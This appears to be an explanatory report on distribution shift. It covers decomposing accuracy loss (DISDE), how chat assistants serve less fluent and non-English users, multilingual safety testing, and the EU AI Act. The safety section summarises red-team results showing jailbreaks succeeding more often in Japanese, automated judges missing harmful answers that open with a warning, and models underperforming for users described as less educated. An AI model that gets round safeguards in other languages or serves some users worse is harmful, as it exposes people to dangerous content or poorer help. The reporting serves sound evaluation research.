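The first bracket measures the effect of harder familiar cases, the second the effect of changed answers, and the third the effect of unfamiliar cases.

Suppose a screening program has an overall error rate of 10% at the source hospital, where half of the patients are under 40 and half are aged 40 to 70. It is wrong for 6% of the younger group and 14% of the older group. At the target hospital, its overall error rate is 25%. Three quarters of the patients there are aged 40 to 70, and the program is wrong for 22% of them. The rest are over 70, and it is wrong for 34% of them. Only patients aged 40 to 70 appear at both hospitals, so they make up the whole shared mix.

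| Patients | Right answers from | Error rate | Increase and its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source mix | Source | 10% | |
| Shared mix | Source | 14% | 4 points, harder familiar cases |
| Shared mix | Target | 22% | 8 points, changed answers |
| Target mix | Target | 25% | 3 points, unfamiliar cases |

A developer with only unlabelled patient data from the target could have predicted the first 4 points, because calculating A requires labels only from the source. Importance weighting would have given an estimate of 14% for the patients it could cover, but the developer would not have foreseen the other 11 points.

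The remedy depends on the cause. If the target population has more of the hard cases already present in the source data, the developer can retrain the model with more weight on the source cases that resemble the target. If the target population includes kinds of patients missing from the source data, the developer can collect examples of them. If the same inputs have different correct answers in the two populations, the developer may need enough new labels to train a new model, or a new input that accounts for the difference.

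With real data, the weights come from a second model that estimates which population each case came from, as in importance weighting. If the two samples are equally large, each source case is weighted by its estimated chance of coming from the target, and each target case by its estimated chance of coming from the source. For example, if an input is three times as common in the target, source cases with that input get a weight of 0.75 and target cases 0.25. Both weighted samples then have the same mix of inputs, so any remaining difference in error comes from the answers. This method requires target labels, but fewer than training a new model would.

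Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on cases where they knew the cause of the shift because they had created it. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, leaving out education. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed much of the drop to changed answers. A new model that included education, still trained only on West Virginia data, was right 70% of the time in Maryland.

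"Changed answers" can mean that the inputs leave something out. Two people with the same recorded details had different chances of being employed because one state had more graduates. A developer who finds this kind of shift should check what information about people the product lacks before paying for thousands of new labels.

In another experiment, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the target was the general population. DISDE attributed most of the drop to unfamiliar cases, and adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, more of the drop came from familiar but harder cases, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

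DISDE can also explain why a remedy fails. Cai and colleagues applied it to a satellite-image model trained to ignore differences between the source and target. The training reduced the loss from differences in the model's internal features, but images with the same features now had different right answers in the two populations. The model was no more accurate in the target than an ordinary one.

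DISDE can't separate the causes of a loss where the source and target populations don't overlap. In the hospital example, the program was wrong for 34% of patients over 70. The right answers for such patients may be different at the target hospital, or the program might have done just as badly on them at the source hospital. The source has no patients over 70, so nobody can tell which, and DISDE counts the whole loss under unfamiliar cases.

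### Which cause dominates

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used DISDE to look for the main cause of accuracy loss across many real shifts, in five tables on American incomes, house moves, public health insurance, road accidents and taxi rides. Hongseok Namkoong co-wrote both this paper and the DISDE paper. Accuracy dropped by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of source and target. Changes in P(Y|X) were the main cause in most of these pairs, 80% according to the paper's introduction and 87.2% according to a later section.

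This is the strongest evidence for insisting on local labels, but Liu and colleagues chose pairs with large drops, and small drops may have other causes. Their outcomes also depend heavily on circumstances that aren't in the tables. In one task, a model trained on New York taxi rides is tested on whether it can predict which rides in Bogotá will last more than 30 minutes, and rides with the same trip details can easily take different amounts of time in different traffic.

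Label shift also changes P(Y|X), so a change in P(Y|X) isn't always concept shift. In the earlier example, where a test moves from a place where 20% of people are ill to one where 2% are, the error rate stays the same but a much larger share of the alarms are false. If the test result is the only input, DISDE attributes a loss of about 7 points to the change in P(Y|X) and an equal gain to the change in the mix of inputs. Correcting the predicted risks would require only the illness rate in the new place, not labels for individual patients.

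Some of the 80–87% may therefore be label shift. In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found that gaps tended to grow with the change in how often each answer occurred, and they suggest that methods robust to label shift might narrow them. DISDE can test for label shift directly, because Cai and colleagues show that it can use the right answer Y in place of the inputs X. If most of the loss then comes from the change in how common each answer is, label shift is the more likely explanation.

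*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 shifts between American states and territories and argues that the main cause depends on the kind of data. It says that changes in the inputs dominate in images, because people label different images consistently, while changes in P(Y|X) dominate in tables, because tables leave out relevant facts. The paper supports its claim about images with an argument rather than a count, and photographs of household objects from around the world show that people can disagree even about what to call a refrigerator. But the face and speech results fit the claim well.

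A developer of face or speech recognition therefore has good reason to start with broader data and to test the product on each group of users. A product that predicts what will happen to people, such as who will repay a loan or return to hospital, needs labelled data from the target population, which neither broader data nor unlabelled inputs can replace. Products that read medical images probably fall in between, because the definition of a tumour is the same in every country, but hospitals may use different cutoffs for calling someone ill.

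Performance in the source also predicts performance in the target less well for products of the second kind. Liu and colleagues found that the relationship between source and target accuracy, which is often nearly linear for image models, became less consistent as changes in P(Y|X) grew. The best model in the source was therefore less likely to be the best in the target. Methods designed for robustness did no better overall than ordinary ones.

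Changing the data helped more than changing the method. Models trained in California to predict who earns more than $50,000 did much worse in Puerto Rico, and the changed answers were mostly among college-educated people in business and educational jobs. Liu and colleagues suspected language was the reason, because these jobs require communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. When they added each person's English ability from the census survey, all 22 methods they tried became more accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding it made no significant difference for models moved from California to South Dakota, so choosing the right input takes some knowledge of the target population.

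Adding 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data improved the models more when all 250 came from the group with changed answers than when they came from a random sample of the population. Finding that group also takes labels, so a developer with a small budget could label a random sample first and then spend the rest where the answers differ.

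## Whether chat assistants serve untested users equally well

Most of the products discussed so far do one job, so their makers can define the right answer and count the errors. People use a chat assistant for many different tasks, such as getting help with a job application or asking about a child's fever, so no single error rate describes how well it serves a population.

Users also write their own inputs, so someone who writes hesitant English gives the assistant a different input from a fluent writer who wants the same thing. The same words can also call for different answers depending on where the user lives, which is an example of concept shift. A person in Madrid and a person in Stockholm might both ask in English what time to invite friends to dinner, and a good answer for one would be a poor answer for the other.

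### The same request in weaker English

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how much wording matters when the request stays the same. They took requests that real people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, all for writing tasks such as drafting an email. A language model translated each request into English up to 14 times, with instructions that set the quality of the writing at one of four levels in each of five respects: content (how fully the writer develops relevant ideas), organization, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). One of the weakest versions begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

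This produced 190,911 English versions. People rated 100 of them on how well they kept the original meaning, and the average was 4.13 out of 5. The researchers then gave 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5. They gave the grader a fluent translation of each request instead of the version the assistant had received, so it graded the answer against what the user had meant.

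The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but the answers were still worse. Each one-level drop in content, vocabulary, language use or mechanics lowered the grade by 0.04 to 0.14 points, with content and mechanics mattering most. Organization was too closely tied to the other features for a separate estimate. People who write weak English are often weak in several of these respects. If the effects add up, as the statistical model assumes, answers to a user one level lower in all four would score 0.26 to 0.46 points lower. By comparison, making a model ten times larger raised the grade by only about 0.21 points.

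Part of this loss may have little to do with fluency. A request with weak content may leave out something the user wanted, and a grader who sees the full version will mark the answer down for missing it. A second comparison used pairs of real requests with similar meanings. Requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still got better answers, but organization made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar got slightly worse answers. The evidence for an overall penalty is therefore stronger than the evidence about any one feature.

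The study also simulated the less fluent users, and all the simulations started from Chinese. It graded only the first reply, whereas a real user can take more time and explain the request again. It tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

In an earlier experiment, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added different short user biographies to the same multiple-choice questions, some from science exams and some about common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Country made much less difference for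 highly educated users, although Claude did worse for highly educated Iranians.

The researchers presented this work at a conference in January 2026, according to MIT News, but the models date from 2024. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but an assistant that remembers past conversations can build up a similar description of its user, so the experiment is worth repeating on current products. Repeating it would also take little extra work, because a biography doesn't change the right answer to a science question, so the developer would need no new labels.

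### Accuracy by language

People who write weak English could use their own language instead. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested what these users would lose. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave 20 models two knowledge tests. MMLU-ProX-Lite has 588 academic multiple-choice questions in English and 28 other languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Wolof. ECLeKTic has questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Models answer in that language and 11 others, without searching the web.

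In the table, the gap is accuracy in the source language minus average accuracy in the other languages. The source language is English for the academic questions and the language of the article for the local facts.

| Model | Academic questions, other languages | Gap (points) | Local facts, other languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.4% | 6.4 | 19.8% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.4% | 4.8 | 22.6% | 5.5 |
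| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.3% | 6.6 | 25.4% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 5.8 | 45.2% | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.1% | −1.4 | 60.5% | 8.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher in other languages than in English on the academic questions, but 8 points lower on local facts. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest gap on local facts, partly because it answered few of those questions correctly in any language.

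Bajpai and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't reward a model for knowing little. They asked each question ten times in each language and fitted

t = m · s

where s is the share of correct attempts in the source language and t is the average share in the others. If m is 1, everything the model knows carries over. On local facts, m was 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash and about 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.7. A fact that Opus always gets right in one language is therefore one it gets wrong about a quarter of the time in another.

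Newer models do better on this measure. The median m on academic questions was 0.73 for models whose training data ended before January 2025 and 0.88 for later ones. On local facts it rose from 0.65 to 0.75. But all the older models were open-weight, while the newer group includes Gemini and Claude, so the comparison mixes age with type of model. The two Gemma models in the table are a fairer comparison, since they are similar in size and come from the same company. From the older Gemma to the newer one, m rose from 0.77 to 0.85 on academic questions and from 0.64 to 0.69 on local facts. Some of the improvement may also come from test questions appearing in the newer models' training data.

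Models have more trouble with local facts partly because these facts are rare in the training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a fact influences a model's training roughly in proportion to how often it appears, and that training on more common material can overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact. Models also split words from less common languages into many small fragments, which makes text in those languages harder to learn from.

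A product's settings also affect the gap. When Gemini 3 Flash did as little reasoning as possible before answering, its gap rose from −1.4 to 3.2 points on academic questions and from 8.0 to 13.4 on local facts. A company that tests a model with full reasoning but releases it at a cheaper setting with less reasoning would underestimate the gap.

Other tests show large differences between models. In *HealMed* (2026), which asks medical questions, proprietary models averaged 79–84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. No open or medically specialized model averaged more than 60% in those languages. The best of these models overall, a version of Qwen3, scored 21.7 points lower in them than in six widely used languages. *Left Behind* (2026) found that models scored 13.8–16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The only model in that study designed to cover many languages did worst, because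 it answered in a related but wrong language. A company's list of supported languages is therefore poor evidence that a model works in them.

Translation scores suggest that models are catching up in their weakest languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score for languages with little training data rose from 0.33 for older models to 0.51 for newer ones, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for widely used languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had less room to improve.

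Some developers publish test results by language. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's accuracy in English and in several low-resource languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, as percentages of their English scores on Global-MMLU, a test in 42 languages. The company advises customers to test any languages they need.

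### Translated questions and local answers

When developers translate a test, they keep the right answers the same. This helps isolate the effect of language, but the test can't detect concept shift. For example, a translated American exam contains nothing about what Moroccan children eat at school.

Scores on a translated test can also rise without the model getting better at the language. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared six open-weight models on a translated mathematics competition. The models' ranking closely matched their ranking on English mathematics (correlation 0.94) but was almost unrelated (−0.09) to their user ratings on LMArena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

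The researchers then had models translate English passages into other languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. These scores correlated with user ratings at 0.94. That is weak evidence for the new test, since the six models were two versions each of three models, and the ratings covered only seven major languages. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 for widely used languages but below 50 for those with little training data. On this scale, a translation scoring under 80 needs human review.

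A better test of local knowledge needs answers from local people. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended one such test, BLEnD, to more than 30 pairs of language and culture. For each new pair, at least five local speakers answered questions about food, family, work and holidays without using search engines or chatbots. The questions had no objectively correct answers, so the test accepted the answers that local people gave.

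The highest-ranked system for short answers combined GPT-5.2 with a search through documents about each region. The table shows its scores on local-language and English questions about the same places.

| Place and local language | Score in local language | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 72.6% | 64.0% |
| Japan, Japanese | 68.2% | 56.2% |
| Basque Country, Basque | 56.4% | 51.6% |
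| Ireland, Irish | 48.8% | 59.4% |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 36.0% | 52.2% |
| Morocco, Arabic | 32.0% | 47.8% |

Users in France and Japan get better answers about local life when they ask in the local language, while users in Morocco and Sri Lanka get better answers in English. Asking in English doesn't remove the differences between countries, though. The system scored 71.4% in English on questions about Australia and 82.2% on questions about Singapore.

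Some scores in local languages may be low because the automatic scorer required the model's words to match a local answer almost exactly. When one team had people check its Persian answers, their ratings were 18 points higher than the automatic scores. This problem should affect the English scores less.

A newer model didn't guarantee a better result, either. GPT-4.1, an older model without the document search, averaged 59.5% on the short-answer questions, the same as the winning system. On multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to pick the local answer from four options, the best system averaged 94.8%. The short-answer score is closer to what a user would experience, because people rarely give a chatbot four options.

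Ousidhoum and colleagues reported results from the new questions separately because some systems had perfect scores on parts of the older set, which has been public since 2024. They suspect that recent models were trained on it.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) describes how a BLEnD question written for one country can be reused for others by translating the text and changing the country's name. The answers are local, but local people may not think to ask the questions. The questions also name the country, which a real user asking about dinner may not do. BLEnD therefore tests a model's knowledge of Morocco, but not its ability to infer that a user is Moroccan.

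### Early users and everyone else

A company could study its assistant's existing users rather than invent questions. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations from 54,841 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories.

Researchers compared how often people used each language with the average MMLU-ProX score of 15 models in that language. People typically used languages with scores below about 65 less than a hundredth as often as English. Above 65, use rose with the score. The average score was 64.6 for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for the African languages tested. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of people there who know English.

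This fits the idea that people avoid languages in which the assistant works badly, but doesn't prove it. Languages with high scores also tend to have more speakers online and in rich countries, and the apparent threshold comes from a smooth curve drawn through a small number of languages. If the threshold is real, models have probably passed it in more languages since 2024. Gemini 3 Flash averages 82% on the shorter version of the test, well above 65, although some of the 28 languages could still be below that.

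The larger problem is that early users are not a random sample of a country's population. Suppose an assistant gives good answers to 90% of requests in English and 60% in the local language. If 80% of early users write in English, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of their answers will be good. But if only 10% of the whole population would write in English, the share of good answers across the population would be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%. If 90% of answers were good in the population the assistant was first tested on, the company would measure a gap of 6 points when the true gap is 27.

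The company could reweight its data by language, as in importance weighting, and recover the 63%. This assumes that early users who write in the local language are like the people who haven't started yet, which is probably false because people who get poor answers tend to leave. Daepp and Slaughter left out anyone with fewer than five conversations because they wanted to study people who found the assistant useful. Schoolwork was also the most common main use in two thirds of countries, and its share was larger in poorer ones, which suggests that many early users there were students. Even 63% may therefore be too high.

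The same arithmetic can mislead a company after release. As non-English speakers become a larger share of the assistant's users, the share of good answers would fall from 84% towards 63% even if the model stayed the same.

### The case that assistants adapt well

A developer who uses one of the strongest models has good reason to expect only a small gap in accuracy between languages, provided the language is one of those tested and the right answer is the same everywhere. In the best recent results, Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy on academic questions across 28 languages and solved 99% of school mathematics problems in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Proprietary models also did well on medical questions in Zulu.

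A test in standard written Hindi or English would miss many people who write in other ways. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models did worse on messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters, a common habit online, even when they seemed to interpret the messages correctly. Models also failed on reasoning problems in African American English that they could solve in standard English, and they had trouble with messages that mix languages.

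Researchers also have little direct evidence about how well assistants serve the people most likely to have trouble with them. Zhou and colleagues simulated their less fluent users, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues mostly invented theirs. Daepp and Slaughter studied real users but didn't grade the answers those users received. A developer planning a release in Morocco could recruit people who have never used a chatbot, let them ask about whatever they need in their own words, and have other Moroccans judge the answers. If 250 people each asked one question and the success rate was 60%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way.

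## Whether safeguards tested in English hold in other languages

An assistant can answer ordinary questions well in a language but handle dangerous ones badly. Developers train assistants to decline harmful requests and answer sensitive questions safely, and they sometimes add filters that check inputs and outputs. Population shift can affect these *safeguards* as it affects the rest of the product. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues found that leading models gave unsafe answers much more often when a malicious request was in a language with little training data. The results of later tests are less consistent and depend heavily on who grades the answers.

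### Two models in ten languages

In early 2025, AI safety institutes and similar public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, but do not say which results belong to which model.

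The English test had 699 prompts about five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking, which here meant attempts to make the model ignore its instructions or reveal a secret. The institutes translated some or all of the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A third language model, the automated judge, decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then made the same two decisions, and theirs replaced the automated judge's wherever they differed.

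On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Answers in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but all languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. A gap of that size can still more than double the rate of unacceptable answers. For example, if the acceptable share falls from 90% in English to 78% in another language, the unacceptable share rises from 10% to 22%.

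Safeguards also varied widely by kind of harm, which the averages don't show. They were strongest for intellectual property in most languages and weakest for jailbreaking in all of them. In Japanese, jailbreaking prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. When the models' answers in Korean and English differed, 98 attempts succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English. In French, the overall gap was only about 1 point because the models did 6 to 8 points better than in English on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking.

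English did relatively badly only on privacy, where it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, though, because with fewer than 150 privacy prompts per language, one language is likely to score high by chance.

The comparison between languages is also uneven. Canada's institute tested Cantonese and Farsi but did not include jailbreaking, so good results in those languages partly reflect easier prompts. The published results come from a single run in each language, although repeated runs in English and Japanese gave similar totals. Few people graded each language, and a single person graded Farsi and Telugu. Newer models have replaced both tested models, one of which officially supported only English. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how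 to test safeguards than about how well current products work.

### When the grading changes with the language

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the automated results at first looked fairly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found errors in them, especially in Telugu and Farsi. A company that had relied only on the automated results could have concluded that language made little difference.

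The full report gives the share of cases in which the judge and the human graders disagreed.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

These figures may combine two kinds of disagreement. France's institute reports that the judge and the institute's graders disagreed in only 3% of cases about whether an answer was acceptable, but in 8% about whether it was a refusal.

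Japan's institute published detailed counts for 400 answers from each model, to prompts on every kind of harm except jailbreaking.

| Japanese answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognized by the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge never flagged an answer that people found acceptable, but it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. It rated 97% of the second model's answers acceptable, while people accepted 92.5%.

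A developer might try to correct for this by measuring what share of unacceptable answers the judge misses and scaling up its count. The correction fails if the share missed changes. A correction based on the first model's figures would estimate 22 unacceptable answers from the second model, when there were 30. A correction from one language could be even further off in another, since the judge made different kinds of mistakes in different languages. In Kiswahili, it also marked some safe answers as unsafe.

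The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. It also had trouble with polite refusals. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt "I can't help with that", which Vij and colleagues attribute to cultural norms. Farsi answers often gave an explanation before refusing, and the judge missed those refusals. A test that simply counts refusals would therefore make an assistant look less safe in a language where people expect indirectness.

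An answer can also pass a safety test because the model failed to understand the request. Many Telugu answers were harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. One model answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts entirely in English, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English. A safe answer in English may be useless to someone who wrote in Telugu. If a model gets better at Telugu, it could also start answering harmful requests it used to misunderstand, so its safety score might fall even if its developer had not weakened any safeguard.

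Translation can change the request. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", so agreeing to it was less clearly wrong. The right answer can also depend on local law. In one prompt, copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was supposed to count as a copyright violation, but the copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese grader was working. Even a perfect translation would not fix this legal mismatch, which is an example of concept shift.

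Human grading was better than the judge's but far from perfect. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. According to Japan's institute, graders could see the judge's verdict while they worked. That may have made them more likely to agree with it. If so, the true rates of disagreement between graders and the judge are higher than those in the table.

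### Separating the causes

If a model gives more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English, its safeguards could be weaker in Swahili generally, or a few prompts could work differently in that language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of each question.

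They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most were smaller, cheaper models. They ran most of them at four settings that control how random the answers are, which made 61 configurations, and asked each question ten times. This produced about 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 graded. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds(safe answer) = θ + δ − β − γ − τ

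Here θ is the model's general robustness and β is the difficulty of the prompt. The difficulty of the language, γ, is the same for every prompt, while τ is the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in that language. The term δ allows a model to be unusually good or bad in one language. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

Suppose θ is 2 and β is 0.5. The chance of a safe answer in English is 82%. In a language where γ is 0.3 and δ is zero, the chance falls to 77%, and if τ is also 1 for this prompt, it falls further to 55%. A developer who saw only the drop from 82% to 55% might pay for more safety training across the whole language, even though most of the drop comes from one prompt or others like it.

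The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to every τ in a language and subtracting 1 from γ doesn't change the predictions. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave most consistently across languages and assumed τ was close to zero for them. This works well if about as many prompts are easier in other languages as are harder. But in a simulation where half of the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen prompts had a gap of their own, which is worse than choosing at random. In a simulation closer to their real data, the figure was 27%. So the exact split between the effects of language and prompt is uncertain.

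The most surprising result, which doesn't depend on that split, is that English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, below even Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The 22 aren't independent, since many are the same model at different settings, but counting each model once gives a similar share, 6 out of 16. The pattern was clearest in xAI's Grok. Its versions that answer without reasoning first gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for its reasoning versions.

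Nobody knows why Grok appeared safer in other languages than in English. Zhang and colleagues checked whether it had misunderstood the prompts, but leaving out the answers that showed misunderstanding changed the rates by less than 1 point. Poor translation is also an unlikely cause, because badly translated prompts tended to get slightly less safe answers, which would make the other languages look worse than English. The prompts were written in English, so they might work best in English, but that should affect every company's models, and the pattern differed between companies. The researchers suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently in training, but they didn't test this.

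Prompts with a large τ tended to concern physical crimes such as theft more than abstract harms such as discrimination. But the language and the type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so a developer can't find most of the gaps by checking a few categories in a few languages. The gaps were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.90 between estimates from two halves of the data.

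Some of the largest gaps came from translation errors. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car had become one about warming it up. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them, although the collection's creators had described the translations as native. Across all prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so mistranslation matters mainly for the extreme cases. The speakers also found a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers, in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps.

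In languages with little training data, models were also more likely to answer the same prompt safely on one try and unsafely on another. A single run, like the one the institutes used, is therefore less reliable in these languages, where testers most need to know the result.

The automated grading was better than in the institutes' exercise. Two people checked 300 of GPT-5.2's judgments about whether an answer was safe, and one agreed with 93% of them and the other with 97%. But that is only 30 cases per language, and even if GPT-5.2 and a person agreed on all 30, they could still disagree on about 10% of all answers in that language. One Grok configuration's unsafe rate was about 4 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge instead of GPT-5.2.

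A developer can predict part of what will happen in an untested language. Zhang and colleagues left one language out and predicted which answers in it would be safe, with an AUC of 0.875. Including τ did not change the AUC, because τ for a new language is unknown until someone tests it. The predictions relied on which models are generally robust and which prompts are generally difficult. A developer could use them to decide where to look first in a new language, but not to identify which prompts will be unusually dangerous there.

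### Four assistants in Persian

*How AI Chatbots Fail Persian Speakers on Antisemitism* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. Researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, ran the tests in March 2026, while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel. They wrote eight questions about the war and about Jews, several built on conspiracy theories or insults, and asked each assistant every question ten times in each language. They report a total of 800 answers, although those numbers multiply to 640.

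All four assistants were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. One question used a derogatory Persian adjective that translates as "Jewlike". Gemini's English answers consistently called the term antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and strategy. When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok answered in English that there was no credible evidence, but in Persian it answered that he was not one in the strictest sense.

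The institutes' Farsi grader had noticed something similar in older models. A model asked about denying girls an education strongly condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it disagreed only mildly and said girls could benefit from school. The grader still had to mark that answer acceptable under the rules. A test that only sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable can therefore miss much of what the ADL describes.

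People may disagree about how firm a Persian answer should be. The ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework and that the adjective is common in everyday Persian. But the Persian answers also had clearer faults. Some treated the war as hypothetical when it had already begun. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. A possible explanation is that the assistants searched the web less often when people asked in Persian, which would be a fault in the product built around the model.

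The study gives no failure rates, so it can't show how often any of this happens. The researchers translated the Persian answers with a Gemini model, although Gemini was one of the assistants tested, and a native speaker checked only a random sample of 20 and some key passages. Machine translation could have made some Persian answers sound vaguer than they were, but it is much less likely to have removed the links or the references to the war. In its press release about the study, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), ADL asks companies to audit their safeguards in every language they support and to publish how their models handle antisemitic content.

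### What developers test

Developers acknowledge that their own testing is limited. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in 2026. The brief reports that safety training rarely happens in languages other than English, and then only in a few widely used ones. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English.

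The Frontier Model Forum recommends having native speakers write new tests rather than relying on translations, and checking automated judges separately in each language. It also wants developers to report results by language and type of harm, because a problem like the one in Japanese would not show up in a single overall score, and to report how often graders disagreed. Since no company can test every language fully, it suggests full testing for a priority group, basic testing for a second group and a minimum standard for the rest.

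It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. When safeguards fail outside English, developers often don't know whether the model or the filters around it caused the failure, and the remedy depends on the cause. The ADL tested finished products, while the institutes tested models that people can download and build into their own products. A good result for a model or a product doesn't establish that the other is safe.

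A buyer also can't infer from a model's accuracy in a language that its safeguards work there. Testing the safeguards takes a separate set of prompts and people to grade the answers. About 7.5% of the second model's answers in Japanese were unacceptable. Estimating a rate like that to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 430 human-graded answers in each language, and about as many again for each type of harm that needs its own estimate.

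## Whether approval in one region should count in another

A company that has tested a product thoroughly in one region wants regulators elsewhere to accept the results. Accepting them brings useful products to people sooner, spares companies the cost of repeating tests, and helps countries that can't afford to run their own. Foreign data may also be the only good evidence about rare events, since a small country may not have enough cases of a disease, or enough car crashes, for a precise estimate.

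A foreign test can miss something that matters locally. A retinal program approved by the US Food and Drug Administration raised too many false alarms in northern India. Chen and colleagues reviewed medical AI and found lower accuracy in tests outside the place where it was developed.

A regulator can accept foreign data but still make its own decision, as the FDA does with medical devices. It can also accept another regulator's decision, as EU vehicle law allows.

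### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers any company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, wherever the company built it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Article 10(4) requires the data for training and testing such a system to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), authorities presume that a system complies with this requirement if its developer has trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting.

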